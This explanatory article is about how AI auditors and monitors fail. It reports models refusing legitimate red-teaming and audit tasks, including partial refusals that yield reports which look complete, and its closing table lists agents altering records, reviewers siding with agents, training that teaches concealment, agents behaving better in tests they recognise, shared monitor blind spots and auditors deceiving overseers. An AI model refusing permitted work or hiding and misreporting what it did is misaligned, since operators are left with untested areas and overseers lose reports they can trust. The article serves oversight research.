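A red-teamer has to invent harmful requests, and an auditor has to read about harmful behaviour. Training models to avoid harm can lead them to refuse both jobs. Two auditors, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to work for Hall and Thompson. The researchers suspect that different wording would have persuaded them, but stayed close to METR's original to keep the results comparable.

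The models that refused Dreadnode's tasks mistook legitimate tests for harmful requests. According to Help Net Security, the most strictly trained models refuse to write attacks on sensitive subjects such as self-harm or chemical and biological weapons. An auditor that refuses these tasks leaves untested the areas where a missed fault could do the most damage.

Partial refusals, like those in AISI's table, are more dangerous than open refusals, which are easy to notice, because the auditor may do some of the work and return a report that looks complete. If it skips 50 of 500 scenarios and finds no faults in the rest, the operator should record 450 passes and 50 untested scenarios rather than 500 passes.

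Developers can avoid most refusals by using a "helpful-only" model, a version without the usual safeguards. Anthropic used one based on Opus 4.8 as an investigator in its audit. OpenAI's hacking filters initially hindered the Hugging Face investigation, and Wijk and colleagues say access to GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters was crucial.

But a model that will write any attack for a tester will also write one for a criminal, so developers can't offer such a model to everyone. Outside auditors then depend on the developer for their tools as well as their access, which gives the developer another way to influence them. Auditors could instead use an openly available model or one with looser safeguards, as Dreadnode did, but it may be less capable than the agents they are testing.

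### Which failures have actually happened

The table ranks the failures by how directly researchers have observed them:

| Failure | Status | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors refuse to work | Observed in practice | Two Claude models refused to label transcripts for Hall and Thompson |
| Agents alter records | Observed in practice, on a small scale | Over 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined |
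| Reviewers side with agents | Observed in practice and shown in experiments | GPT-5.6 Sol's accounts of the Hugging Face attack |
| Training teaches concealment | Shown in an experiment | Baker and others' penalties for visible plans to cheat |
| Agents behave better in tests they recognise | Recognition measured, effect on behaviour disputed | AISI's tests and conflicting experiments |
| Monitors share blind spots | Shown for exam questions, only argued for groups of agents | Kim and colleagues' comparison of over 350 models |
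| AI auditors deliberately deceive overseers | Only argued | Wijk and colleagues could not rule it out |

This ranking partly reflects how easy each failure is to observe, not how dangerous it is. Outright refusal comes first largely because nobody can overlook it, though an operator can usually solve it by choosing another model. Shared blind spots and deception rank low partly because they are hard to observe. If three monitors all miss the same attack, or an auditor lies successfully, the operator sees the same clean report as when nothing has gone wrong.
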